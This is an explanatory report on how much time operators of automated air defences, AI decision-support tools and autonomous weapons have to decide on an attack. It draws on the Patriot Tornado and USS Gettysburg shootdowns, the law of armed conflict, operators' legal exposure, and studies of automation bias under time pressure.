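# Decision time and the legal exposure of people who operate automated targeting systems

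## Automated targeting, its operators and the rules they answer to

An automated targeting system is equipment or software that does some of the work of finding, identifying, ranking or attacking targets. Air defences have used such systems for decades because aircraft and missiles arrive faster than people can plot them by hand. More recently, armed forces have added software that proposes targets and weapons that pick their own target once someone has switched them on. In nearly all of these systems, a person called the operator still approves the attack, activates the weapon, or watches it and can stop it. The commander, who sets the conditions for using the system, is usually someone else, though a ship's captain can be both. If the attack hits the wrong people, the operator may have to answer for a decision that took less than a minute.

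### A minute in Kuwait

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base, killing both people aboard. Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming directly at them. They sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, and fired when they received no reply.

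According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Most of the problems that affected their decision had arisen earlier and elsewhere. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as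 its flight path changed. But if it had been an anti-radiation missile, holding fire could have killed them.

The American investigation found no negligence by the crew, and American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) records that nobody faced charges or discipline.

In a very similar incident in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two of its own navy's jets in the Red Sea, mistaking them for anti-ship cruise missiles during an attack by Yemen's Houthi forces. One missile destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected and survived, and the other narrowly missed. The ship's IFF was not working properly and the sailors on watch did not know it, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. This time the investigators blamed the person who decided to fire. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable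 mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* quotes their report as calling the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent". They judged the decision against all the information available to the captain, including signs that the aircraft were friendly, and concluded that the captain could have understood and mitigated the equipment faults. The Patriot investigators had asked mainly whether the crew followed procedures and rules of engagement (the orders on when to fire), which explains much of the difference between the two verdicts.

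### Three kinds of system

Patriot and its naval counterpart Aegis, which the Gettysburg carries, are *automated air defences*. Both date from the 1980s and have an automatic mode for raids too large for people to handle, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. In Patriot's manual mode the operator has to order each engagement, while in "auto-fire" the system engages the selected target by itself, according to Blanchard and Bruun's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025). The operator can therefore only veto a shot in auto-fire, so freezing allows a shot that it would have prevented in manual mode.

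A *decision-support system* is software that proposes targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. It may flag relevant information, forecast what an enemy will do, or recommend a target and a way of attacking it. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir, which the US military uses in every one of its combatant commands, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). American forces also drew on a range of AI tools in their campaign against Iran in early 2026, in which they hit 1,000 targets within the first 24 hours, as Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports. (That is a rate for the whole force. It does not reveal how long anyone looked at any one target.)

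Here the operator approves or rejects a proposal. As Blanchard and Bruun point out, a false identification by such software harms nobody until a person accepts and acts on it. Human approval can therefore be a safeguard, but it is a weak one if the operator suffers from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It also means that when a false identification does lead to harm, a person has approved the mistake.

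An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. CNAS distinguished it from ordinary guided weapons, such as guided missiles, whose targets a person chooses before activating them. The American CAPTOR mine, which entered service in 1979, is a simple example of an autonomous weapon. It was anchored in deep water, where it listened for submarines and would release a torpedo on detecting a hostile one, without the person who had activated the mine ever seeing the submarine.

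These kinds of system are not clearly separated. Under the definition just given, Patriot is a supervised autonomous weapon in auto-fire mode and close to decision support in manual mode, so flipping one switch can change which kind an operator is using. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some newer weapons can operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict how troops use them. States also don't share a definition. The American categories, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains, rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. These categories may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. An operator's legal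 position depends less on the label than on whether they approved a particular target, failed to veto one, or activated a weapon that had not yet found one.

### The steps of an attack

Military writers call the six steps from first sight to impact the "detect-to-engage" sequence, or the kill chain. The Tornado went through all of them.

1. **Detect.** A sensor picks something up. In Kuwait this was the battery's radar.
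2. **Identify.** Software, people or both work out what it is. The Patriot computer classed the Tornado by its flight profile and the missing IFF reply.
3. **Decide.** The operator approves the attack, vetoes it or lets it run.
4. **Launch.** The weapon leaves.
5. **Guide.** It flies towards the target, steered by its own sensors or from outside.
6. **Strike.** Force reaches the target, or whatever is there by then.

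*Review time* is how long a person can examine a proposed target before having to approve or veto it. It covers the third step and as much of the second as the operator can see. For the Patriot crew it was about a minute. Against the newest missiles it is shorter. In *An Operator's View on the Hypersonic Threat*, Van Wuytswinkel, a former Patriot fire unit commander, and Anderson (2025) write that defenders have "mere seconds to verify, identify, prioritize, decide, and engage". The two officers list the questions defenders must answer in that time, including whether the threatened place is on the list of things to defend, whether the warhead might be nuclear, and how many interceptors to fire.

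*Time to effect* is the time from the human decision to the weapon's strike, including launch and flight. It can be very short. In 1992, the American carrier USS Saratoga mistakenly launched two missiles at a Turkish ship during an exercise, and they struck its bridge 17 seconds later, according to the Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap*.

The *last abort point* is the last moment within the time to effect at which someone can still stop or divert the attack. If nobody can stop or divert the weapon after launch, the last abort point is the launch itself. If someone can, they still have to learn of the mistake in time and give the order. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), citing the investigation, reports that the battle watch captain did not give an order to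 hold or cease fire until almost five minutes later. The ship's two launches came within about a minute of each other, so an order that late could not have saved either jet.

The six steps do not always come in this order. A decision-support system may propose a target long before any aircraft takes off, so that hours pass between the decision and the launch and the target has time to move or change. With an autonomous weapon, the human decision comes before detection. The operator has no proposed target to examine, so review time in the strict sense is zero, and the time to effect lasts as long as the weapon searches or waits.

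### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to a war may fight. Its rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but its core rules on attacks also bind them as customary law. Three of the rules on attacks are relevant here.

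*Distinction* is the duty to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. An operator who knowingly fires at an airliner full of passengers violates it.

*Proportionality* applies when the target is lawful but civilians are nearby. It prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test is based on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so severe civilian harm does not by itself prove a breach.

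*Precautions in attack* are the practical duties that put the other two rules into effect. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time. Decision time matters in law mostly because of that word, since a check that is easy in an hour may be impossible in ten seconds.

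The three rules protect civilians and others who are out of the fight, so none of them covered the Tornado, an allied warplane on a combat mission. The Patriot and Gettysburg cases are still useful because investigators have documented them in unusual detail, and because the operator sees much the same sequence on screen when the aircraft is civilian. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. CNAS attributes the mistake to the mental overload of commanders who were facing several threats at once.

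Armed forces also set their own rules. The main American text is the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so "with appropriate care" and in line with the law of war, according to the department's summary. The weapons' design must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive sets no minimum time for a decision. Formal Australian doctrine does not yet provide procedures for AI-assisted targeting, so The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, has published an article with draft procedures that units could try out.

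States disagree about whether existing law is enough. In November 2026 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most of the governments taking part held that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions. Experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and the states will then decide whether to make it binding. Until then, operators remain subject to the general rules.

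### Who answers, and how

When an attack breaks one of these rules, responsibility falls first on the state. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do and owes reparation for violations, whether or not any individual is found guilty. A crime requires a particular person, an act by that person, and the state of mind specified by the offence (the mental element). A state can therefore be in breach while no one is guilty, for instance where the failure was spread over software settings, training and missing radios, as it was in Kuwait. Conversely, an operator who carelessly shoots down a friendly aircraft may have committed an offence under national military law even though the state has broken no rule on the protection of civilians.

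Legal exposure, the range of consequences an operator may face, has four levels:

- **Prosecution for a war crime**, in a national or international court, for serious violations such as deliberately attacking civilians.
- **Prosecution under military or ordinary criminal law**, for offences such as dereliction of duty or manslaughter.
- **Disciplinary punishment**, such as a reprimand or lost pay, which a superior can usually impose without a full trial.
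- **Loss of post**, which requires no offence at all, only that superiors have lost confidence in the person.

The upper two levels tend to leave a public record, but the lower two often do not, so it is hard to say how often operators are punished. The Navy publicly relieved the captain of the carrier Harry S. Truman after a collision in February 2025, citing a loss of confidence (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025). The Gettysburg's captain also left that winter, but after a standard two-year tour, and the redacted investigation does not make clear whether the Navy fired him for cause (The Washington Times, 2025). TWZ reports that a senior officer told reporters "accountability actions were taken across all the operators involved" but declined to publish them.

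The time operators get may not match what a court or a superior can punish them for. An operator might be punished for not making a check that nobody could have made in the time. Or the rules might permit so quick a shot that nobody is punished for a mistaken one, as happened in Kuwait, where two people died. The American investigators found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within their procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry traced much of the cause to decisions made long before the crew had their one minute to decide.

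## How long the interval is, from detection to impact

The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute because that was what the other steps of the attack left them. Their radar first had to find and follow the aircraft, and an interceptor would then need time to reach it. For any defence against something that is flying towards it, the budget is:

review time = (detection distance − minimum intercept distance) ÷ speed of the threat − tracking time − system delay − interceptor flight time

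The division gives the time from first detection to the last useful interception. The subtractions remove the seconds before the operator has anything to judge and the seconds after the last moment to fire.

### The budget for a defensive shot

*Detection distance* is how far away the sensor first picks up the threat. For a missile that skims the sea, the curve of the Earth sets the upper limit. In a straight line from height h, the horizon is √(2Rh) away, where R is the Earth's radius. A radar can see a missile no farther away than the sum of their two horizon distances. The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, so engineers treat R as a third larger than it is. With heights in metres, the radar horizon in kilometres is then 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height). Without the adjustment for bending, the factor would be 3.57. A missile shortens the detection distance by flying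 lower. Jamming and clutter (stray echoes from waves, dust or land) can shorten it further.

*Minimum intercept distance* is the shortest distance from the ship or base at which destroying the threat still protects it. Debris from a missile that breaks up too close can still hit the ship, and the interceptor needs some room to steer. A defender who has to intercept farther out has less time to decide, because the threat reaches the intercept point sooner and the interceptor takes longer to get there.

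*Tracking time* is the time it takes to work out a target's course and speed from repeated radar measurements. *System delay* is the time that computers, data links and launchers take. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, then head of the Aegis ballistic missile defence programme, said in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* (2021) that engineers count this delay in milliseconds and that "any delay can be lethal". Even a perfect display shows where the target was when the radar pulse bounced off it, so the software has to predict where the target will be. *Interceptor flight time* is the distance to the meeting point divided by the interceptor's average speed.

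For a ship's radar 20 m above the water and a missile flying at 5 m, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (√20 + √5), or about 27.6 km. If the ship must intercept at 5 km or beyond, the missile has 22.6 km to cover before the last possible interception point. This example assumes that tracking, delay and interceptor flight take 20 seconds in total. A missile at 290 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers the 22.6 km in 78 seconds, which leaves about 58 seconds to decide. A missile at 850 m/s, two and a half times the speed of sound, covers it in under 27 seconds, which leaves about 7.

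The second missile is about three times as fast but leaves only a ninth of the time, because the 20 seconds of overhead do not shrink. At 1,130 m/s there would be nothing left. The result is also quite sensitive to the other assumptions:

| Case | Missile at 290 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 58 s | 7 s |
| Missile flies at 3 m | 51 s | 4 s |
| Radar stands 40 m up | 84 s | 16 s |
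| Overhead is 10 s | 68 s | 17 s |
| Ship must intercept at 10 km or beyond | 41 s | under 1 s |

The last row overstates the time available, since the interceptor would take longer to reach a more distant missile. Against the fast missile, halving the overhead helps slightly more than doubling the height of the radar, which no ship can easily do. A sensor on another platform helps most. Druggan told CSIS that newer Aegis ships can use another platform's radar data to fire at missiles beyond their own horizon. If an aircraft spotted the 850 m/s missile at 60 km, the 7 seconds would become about 45, minus any delay from the extra data link. Each link also adds some position error.

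These times assume a single missile. Aegis's designers expected many missiles to arrive almost together. An operator who handled six of the slower ones one at a time would have less than ten seconds for each.

Patriot does a similar subtraction for its operator. According to the Department of the Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), the computer takes the time the target needs to reach a defended place and subtracts the interceptor's flight time. The result is the "time-to-last-launch". At zero, an interceptor ordered to fire immediately would meet the target at the edge of the defended place. Below zero, the target may get through first. The console alerts the operator when the figure first drops below ten seconds. Another countdown shows when the target will be close enough for a good chance of a hit. The best time to fire is between the moments when the two countdowns reach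 zero, though the operator can start examining the target earlier. The calculation assumes that the target will turn to attack, so a misidentified airliner would get the same kind of countdown as a bomber.

Combat figures are rarer, but the US Navy has given some for the Red Sea. In February 2024 Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told CBS that a destroyer captain has about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot down a Houthi anti-ship ballistic missile, which travels at about 3,000 miles an hour (1,340 m/s). Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, gave the same figure and added that the crew can see such a missile one to two minutes out, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. Most of that one to two minutes is therefore not available for the decision. The captain has time to decide only because a ballistic missile climbs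 high enough for radar to detect it far beyond the sea-level horizon. In the example above, a sea-skimming missile at that speed would leave no time.

Cooper also told CBS that about 75 seconds pass between launch and impact, according to the Palestine Chronicle. At 1,340 m/s, a missile covers about 100 km in that time. Some Houthi missiles can reach about 480 km, and a launch from farther away should give more warning. The crew has to decide how to engage a missile as well as whether to. Task & Purpose reports that the crew of another destroyer, USS Carney, had to detect a missile and work out how to engage it within seconds.

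### Times by class of weapon

Some defences leave no time for review. Active protection systems such as Trophy and Iron Fist sit on armoured vehicles and destroy incoming rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles within milliseconds, according to ARI's policy paper *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* (2026). A rocket fired from 100 m away at 300 m/s arrives in a third of a second, so the crew decides only whether to have the system switched on. Systems that shoot down rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs have a little longer, intercepting them within seconds of radar detection.

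Ships' close-in guns are in a similar position because they are the defense left when longer-range missiles have missed or nobody fired them. In early 2024, an American destroyer in the Red Sea used its gun against a Houthi cruise missile a mile away. At 290 m/s, the missile would have reached the ship in about five and a half seconds.

The table compares these times with those of weapons that attack at a distance. The times to effect for bombs, drone-launched missiles, cruise missiles and terminally guided drones are calculated from round numbers, and a real attack could easily take half or twice as long.

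| Weapon | Review time | Time to effect | Last abort point | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle protection system | None | Milliseconds | Before the threat appears, by switching the system off | ARI |
| Close-in gun | Seconds, or none in automatic mode | Seconds | While the gun is firing, though rounds in the air will carry on | ARI, for guns against rockets and shells |
| Patriot | About a minute in Kuwait; a pause of 0 to 30 s in automatic mode | The interceptor's flight | Until interception, in the 1987 version | British inquiry; Department of the Army |
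| Aegis | 9 to 15 s against a ballistic missile | Less than the 1 to 2 minutes of warning | Varies with the missile | Rev |
| Guided bomb | Minutes or more, if the aircraft can wait | 35 s from 6,000 m, ignoring drag | Release, or later if someone can redirect the bomb | Arithmetic |
| Drone-launched missile | Minutes or more, if the drone can wait | 27 s over 8 km at 300 m/s | Launch, or later if someone can redirect the missile | Arithmetic |
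| Cruise missile | Hours or days for a fixed target | 70 minutes over 1,000 km at 240 m/s | Launch, unless the missile has a data link | Arithmetic |
| Loitering munition | None for a target it selects itself | Flight plus search | Launch, unless the munition has a data link | CNAS |
| Drone with automatic terminal guidance | Until the operator marks the target | 20 s over the last 500 m at 25 m/s | Marking the target, if the link then fails | Arithmetic |

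ARI gives shorter figures than these for the big air defence systems. It says human supervisors of Patriot and Aegis have only a few seconds, and that the Patriot operator in Kuwait had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The British inquiry's figure of about one minute is more credible for that case, because the inquiry examined it directly. The figures may also differ because they measure different intervals. An operator can have a symbol on the screen for a minute and still have only a few seconds to act on a recommendation.

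In air defence, time is short before the decision, because the enemy chooses when to launch and the defender must decide in whatever time remains. The people planning a long-range attack usually set the timing themselves. They might study a building for a week before launching a cruise missile at it. The missile may then fly for over an hour, during which they can do little unless it has a data link.

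During that hour a ship making 30 knots could travel about 65 km. The designers of the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s and never used in combat, had to allow for this movement. According to CNAS, if the missile found nothing at the end of its flight, it would search the area that the target could have reached since launch. The radius of that area is proportional to the flight time, so doubling the flight time quadruples the area to search and gives the missile more chances to find the wrong ship.

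The Pentagon declined to field another searching weapon partly for this reason. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers. It worked in tests, but officials thought the risk of attacking the wrong target was too high, especially if the search covered more ground or lasted longer. No one could stop the weapon after launch without a data link, which would have added cost and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit.

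Air defences can sometimes stop a shot after launch too, but the operator has very little time to do so. In the 1987 version of Patriot, the radar steers the interceptor all the way. Switching off the radar is a drastic way to cancel one shot, because it destroys every interceptor in flight and the battery loses its tracks. Among the several kinds of missile that Aegis ships carry, the older SM-2 needs an illuminating radar in its last phase, according to *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a Navy training text. Cutting the illumination should therefore make it miss. A missile with its own active seeker doesn't depend on that illumination.

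### Physics, communications, procedure and tempo

Radar cannot detect a missile through the Earth, and the defender cannot make the missile slow down. For vehicle protection systems and for defences against rockets and shells, physics determines almost the whole interval, and any army with the same equipment would face the same limit. The other limits are easier to change, although often the operator is not the one who can change them.

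*Communications* problems can shorten both the time to decide before launch and the time to abort after it. A distant sensor extends the warning only if its data arrives quickly and is accurate enough to aim with. After launch, a data link lets operators abort closer to impact, but jamming can make their last chance to abort earlier again. The battery in Kuwait could make less use of its minute because its radios were missing.

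*Procedure* covers the steps that an armed force requires before firing. American warships have used "weapon postures" that determine how many of these steps they complete in advance. In the most ready posture in FAS's *Weapon Posture 1*, an old Navy training slide, the crew have already installed the firing devices and must take only a few more actions before the ship can shoot. Checks also take time. When a Patriot battalion asks a battery to query an aircraft's IFF, the console reports the query as incomplete if four seconds pass without success. Four seconds are easy to spare against the slow missile in the example, but they are more than half of the review time against the fast one.

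With *chosen tempo*, by contrast, the deadline comes from a decision to work fast. In the US Army's Project Convergence exercise in 2020, AI found potential targets in satellite images and the system passed them to artillery in "tens of seconds", compared with tens of minutes for the traditional process. A person approved each order before it went to the guns. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, gave these figures in Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* (2021). He recalled that in Afghanistan a military lawyer had always been at the map when commanders discussed a strike, and predicted that in a future war "you're not going to have 30 seconds" for that.

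That prediction treats two different situations as one. Murray also described a swarm of a hundred drones flying low and jamming sensors, and asked whether a person could make a hundred separate decisions in time. A person probably couldn't, and the limit there is physical. But a vehicle in a satellite image is usually no immediate threat to the person who approves the strike, and taking thirty seconds to consult a lawyer would often do little harm. Sometimes the delay would let the target escape, and LOCAAS was built because some launchers fire and then drive off. Somebody has to establish that this time pressure exists for the particular target, because it doesn't follow from the speed of the software. The same question arises on a larger scale with AI target lists.

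ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack, for cases where the interval is not already fixed by physics. Commanders could waive the rule for operational need, and it would not apply to vehicle protection systems or other defences against incoming munitions. ARI concedes that if China or Russia fielded systems that engage at machine speed, the delay would put American forces at a disadvantage.

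The 1987 Patriot manual already describes an "operator override time", which keeps a target on the operator's list for a set period before the system fires automatically. The battalion or the battery can set it anywhere from 0 to 30 seconds. ARI's rule would in effect forbid the lowest settings for some kinds of target. A setting of 5 seconds would barely fit into the 7 seconds that the fast missile leaves, and a setting of 30 would be too long. A slow aircraft that is a minute away leaves time for a longer setting, so zero is a choice. Who made that choice matters if the operator later has to explain why nobody checked the aircraft's route.

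### What silence means in each mode

The operating mode determines what happens when an operator does nothing. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes three modes. In semi-autonomous operation, the machine stops after each task and waits for approval, so it does not fire if the operator does nothing. In supervised autonomous operation, it fires unless someone intervenes. In fully autonomous operation, nobody can intervene in time, so the operator's inaction makes no difference.

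The Department of the Army manual uses the term "semiautomatic" for Patriot's manual mode, in which the operator orders each shot. If the operator hesitates until the time-to-last-launch runs out, the effect is the same as refusing to fire, and if the target was a real missile, the crew may be among the people it hits. In automatic mode, a dash beside the countdown shows that only the pause for operator review is delaying the launch.

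Even in automatic mode, silence doesn't permit a shot at everything. It depends on how the computer has labelled the target and on the area's weapons control status:

- Under "weapons hold", the system engages nothing automatically.
- Under "weapons tight", it engages targets that carry the label hostile.
- Under "weapons free", it also engages unknown ones.

If nobody selects a status, the system uses "weapons tight". Higher headquarters normally decides the status, so one order can make an operator's silence about an unidentified aircraft count as consent to fire rather than refusal.

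The label usually comes from the computer as well. It assesses the aircraft's location, speed, IFF response and jamming, adding points for friendly signs and subtracting them for hostile ones. It uses separate sets of points for peacetime, rising tension and war, so the battery might fire on an aircraft one day but not another, even if the aircraft flies the same route and the operator doesn't intervene on either day. Just before launch, the system sends a last IFF query, and a valid encrypted reply cancels the shot. If the battery's IFF equipment is unavailable, the system proceeds without the query.

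The operator can overrule most labels by hand, but the 1987 manual recommends automatic identification because it is faster and more consistent. Automatic engagement is also its preferred mode, because the Army expected future battles to be intense. Neither is unreasonable in a heavy raid, but when there is one odd track in a quiet sky, they mean the operator has to notice the problem and act within the override time to prevent a mistake.

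Aegis has four modes, which Druggan listed for CSIS as manual, semi-auto, auto and auto special. In manual, the crew do everything. In semi-auto, the system suggests an action. Auto takes the process as far as the firing step and sometimes through it. Auto special is fully automatic and is for use only in certain situations. The crew write the rules for these responses beforehand, in what the Navy calls weapons doctrine, and can keep a person in the loop for the last step. A "fire integrity" switch determines whether the system can launch at all. If the crew do nothing while the switch is set to non-firing, the system won't launch, even in the automatic modes. When the switch is set to firing and nobody is in the loop for the last step, the system will launch a missile at any target that meets the rules unless someone stops it.

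In automatic mode the Phalanx, the usual close-in gun on American warships, picks a threat, fires and checks whether it destroyed the threat. In manual mode it recommends firing and waits for the operator. The Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, which coordinates several weapons, likewise either recommends engaging or acts on its own. Its automatic response can also be jamming, chaff (a cloud of radar-reflecting strips) or a decoy, and a decoy launched by mistake is unlikely to kill anyone.

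Another weakness of supervision is that the system may repeat an error while the operator is still working out what is wrong. Scharre attributes the delay to slow communications and to the time a person needs to understand the failure and choose a remedy. In the extreme case, nobody can stop the weapon, and it keeps firing until it runs out of ammunition. A fully equipped Patriot battery of the 1987 type had 32 missiles ready to fire.

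In Druggan's account, the Navy holds the commanding officer accountable for any weapon that leaves the ship, whatever the level of automation, and "we can't blame the algorithm for a mishap". A captain who put the ship into an automatic mode would be accountable for a bad shot an hour later, even if nobody on board touched a switch in the final minute.

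## What a person can judge in a few seconds

A destroyer captain may have only 9 to 15 seconds to respond to a ballistic missile, which is more than enough time to press a button. How much the captain can judge in that time depends on what they knew beforehand and how far they rely on the computer for the rest. Psychologists have studied both factors for decades, though mostly with simpler tasks than a real engagement and often with people who were in no danger.

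### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

*Situational awareness* is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. The usual account, from the engineer Mica Endsley in 1995, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) relies on these levels to argue for a minimum decision time. Because each level builds on the one before, the time needed for each adds to the total.

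An air defence operator first has to perceive the symbol on the screen, its height and speed, and the lack of an IFF reply. The eye sees only a small patch of a display sharply at any moment, so five readings in five places take about five glances.

*Understanding* means interpreting the readings together. A missing reply probably means broken equipment if the aircraft is on schedule in an airliner corridor, but it looks like part of an attack if the aircraft is flying low and fast from an enemy base. To tell which it is, the operator may have to look up a flight schedule, or radio another unit and wait for an answer.

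*Projecting* takes time for a different reason. The operator has to see how the target's course, speed or height is changing, and an airliner climbing at 10 metres a second gains only 50 metres in five seconds. On a display that gives height in hundreds of feet, the figure would change once or twice. Skill doesn't help much, because even a skilled operator has to wait for the aircraft to move. Even then, the operator may overlook the change. The international lawyer Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, notes that operators on the Vincennes ignored information from Aegis that the Iranian airliner was climbing, not descending.

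Operators also have to understand what their own equipment is about to do. In the second Patriot shootdown of a friendly aircraft in 2003, according to ARI, the tactical director ordered launchers to "ready" without knowing or remembering that they would then fire automatically.

An operator who has followed an aircraft for ten minutes has done most of the work of assessing it before the system recommends anything and needs the last seconds only to check that nothing has changed, while one who was watching another part of the screen has to start from the beginning. An investigator reading the log later may see the same number of seconds for both.

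Hurried operators may fall back on a single figure. ARI imagines a naval officer who has time to read a 94% confidence score but not to ask what the other 6% contains. Such a score is easy to misread. Suppose it means that the software correctly labels 94% of hostile boats and 94% of harmless ones, and that one boat in 20 is hostile. Out of 1,000 boats, the software would flag 47 of the 50 hostile ones and 57 of the 950 harmless ones, so more than half of the flagged boats would be harmless. Heller lists ignoring how common something is ("base rate bias") among the errors most likely to distort targeting. No operator will do this calculation in five seconds, and few would know the one-in-20 figure, but the people who set up the system could do the calculation beforehand.

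### Accepting the machine's answer

Checking a recommendation takes time and accepting it takes almost none, so it is reasonable to expect more automation bias when time is short. There is good evidence for the bias itself, but evidence on how much time pressure increases it is more limited.

To measure the bias, researchers often ask people for an answer, show them advice and then let them change their minds. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind that compares the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants practise five times without time pressure or obscured images, then classify ten aircraft. Except in a control condition, they give a first answer and then receive a recommendation from what they are told is either an AI or a human analyst. The recommendation may be right or wrong and comes with high or low confidence. The first answer lets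 researchers distinguish people misled by bad advice from people who were already wrong. The human analyst provides a comparison, because someone who defers equally to both sources trusts advice in general rather than machines in particular.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. If soldiers are similar, a short introduction to an AI tool could make them more likely to rely on it too much than no introduction would.

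The effect was much larger in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Holbrook and colleagues. Participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw a series of pictures for less than a second each, with a mark showing who was an enemy, and then decided from memory whether to fire at one of them. A robot then gave a random recommendation. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, which is chance level. They could not check the robot's recommendation, which made deferring to it more understandable. Many operators are in the same position when the only evidence on the screen comes from the system that made the recommendation.

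The engineer Mary Cummings had reported a similar problem in 2004, using a simulator in which people redirected Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. They tended to accept the computer's recommendation even when it was wrong. ARI quotes her conclusion that higher levels of automation were "not advisable" for such risky, time-critical work.

ARI also cites Cummings, together with a medical review, for the claim that automation bias gets worse as time gets shorter. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, supports only part of that. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it did make participants give more weight to the AI's advice, moving a larger share of the way from their own first estimate to the AI's. When the AI was wrong, performance under time pressure fell by more than the time pressure alone would explain. Overall, though, time pressure reduced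 accuracy less when participants had the AI than when they worked without it.

That result doesn't apply directly to weapons, because a person giving an estimate can move part of the way towards bad advice, while an operator either fires or doesn't. A stronger pull towards the machine's answer would change the decision only for operators who were already close to changing their minds.

People can also trust a machine too little. Heller cites the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017 after its captain had lost faith in a navigation system that kept going wrong. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that during a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help, convinced that it was dangerous. Warning operators that a system is fallible doesn't reliably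 stop them from trusting it too much, and can make them trust it too little. They need to know *when* the machine is likely to be wrong, which is hard to work out from a recommendation and a score.

### Attention, workload and stress

An operator may watch a quiet screen for hours before having a few seconds to decide. According to Heller, the operator can try to stay alert throughout, which is exhausting, or relax and react when the system selects a target. People who switch suddenly from an easy task to a hard one make many mistakes.

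A more reliable system makes this worse, because people check it less. If a system makes one mistake in a thousand recommendations and an operator sees 20 a day, a mistake occurs about every seven weeks. By then the operator has seen many correct recommendations in a row and has had almost no practice at catching a wrong one. Heavy workload adds to the problem, since complacency typically appears when people are also doing other tasks by hand.

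Heller also collects studies of fatigue and fear, with large effects:

- After 49 minutes of a mentally demanding task, soldiers were 16% more likely to shoot at a target by mistake. A later study with a different task put the figure at 33%.
- Anxious police officers made almost twice as many wrong decisions to shoot or hold fire as calm ones, and shot about one in five surrendering suspects.
- Army Rangers and Navy SEALs in a harsh simulation of combat, with little sleep, did worse on tests of attention, memory and reasoning than people who are drunk.

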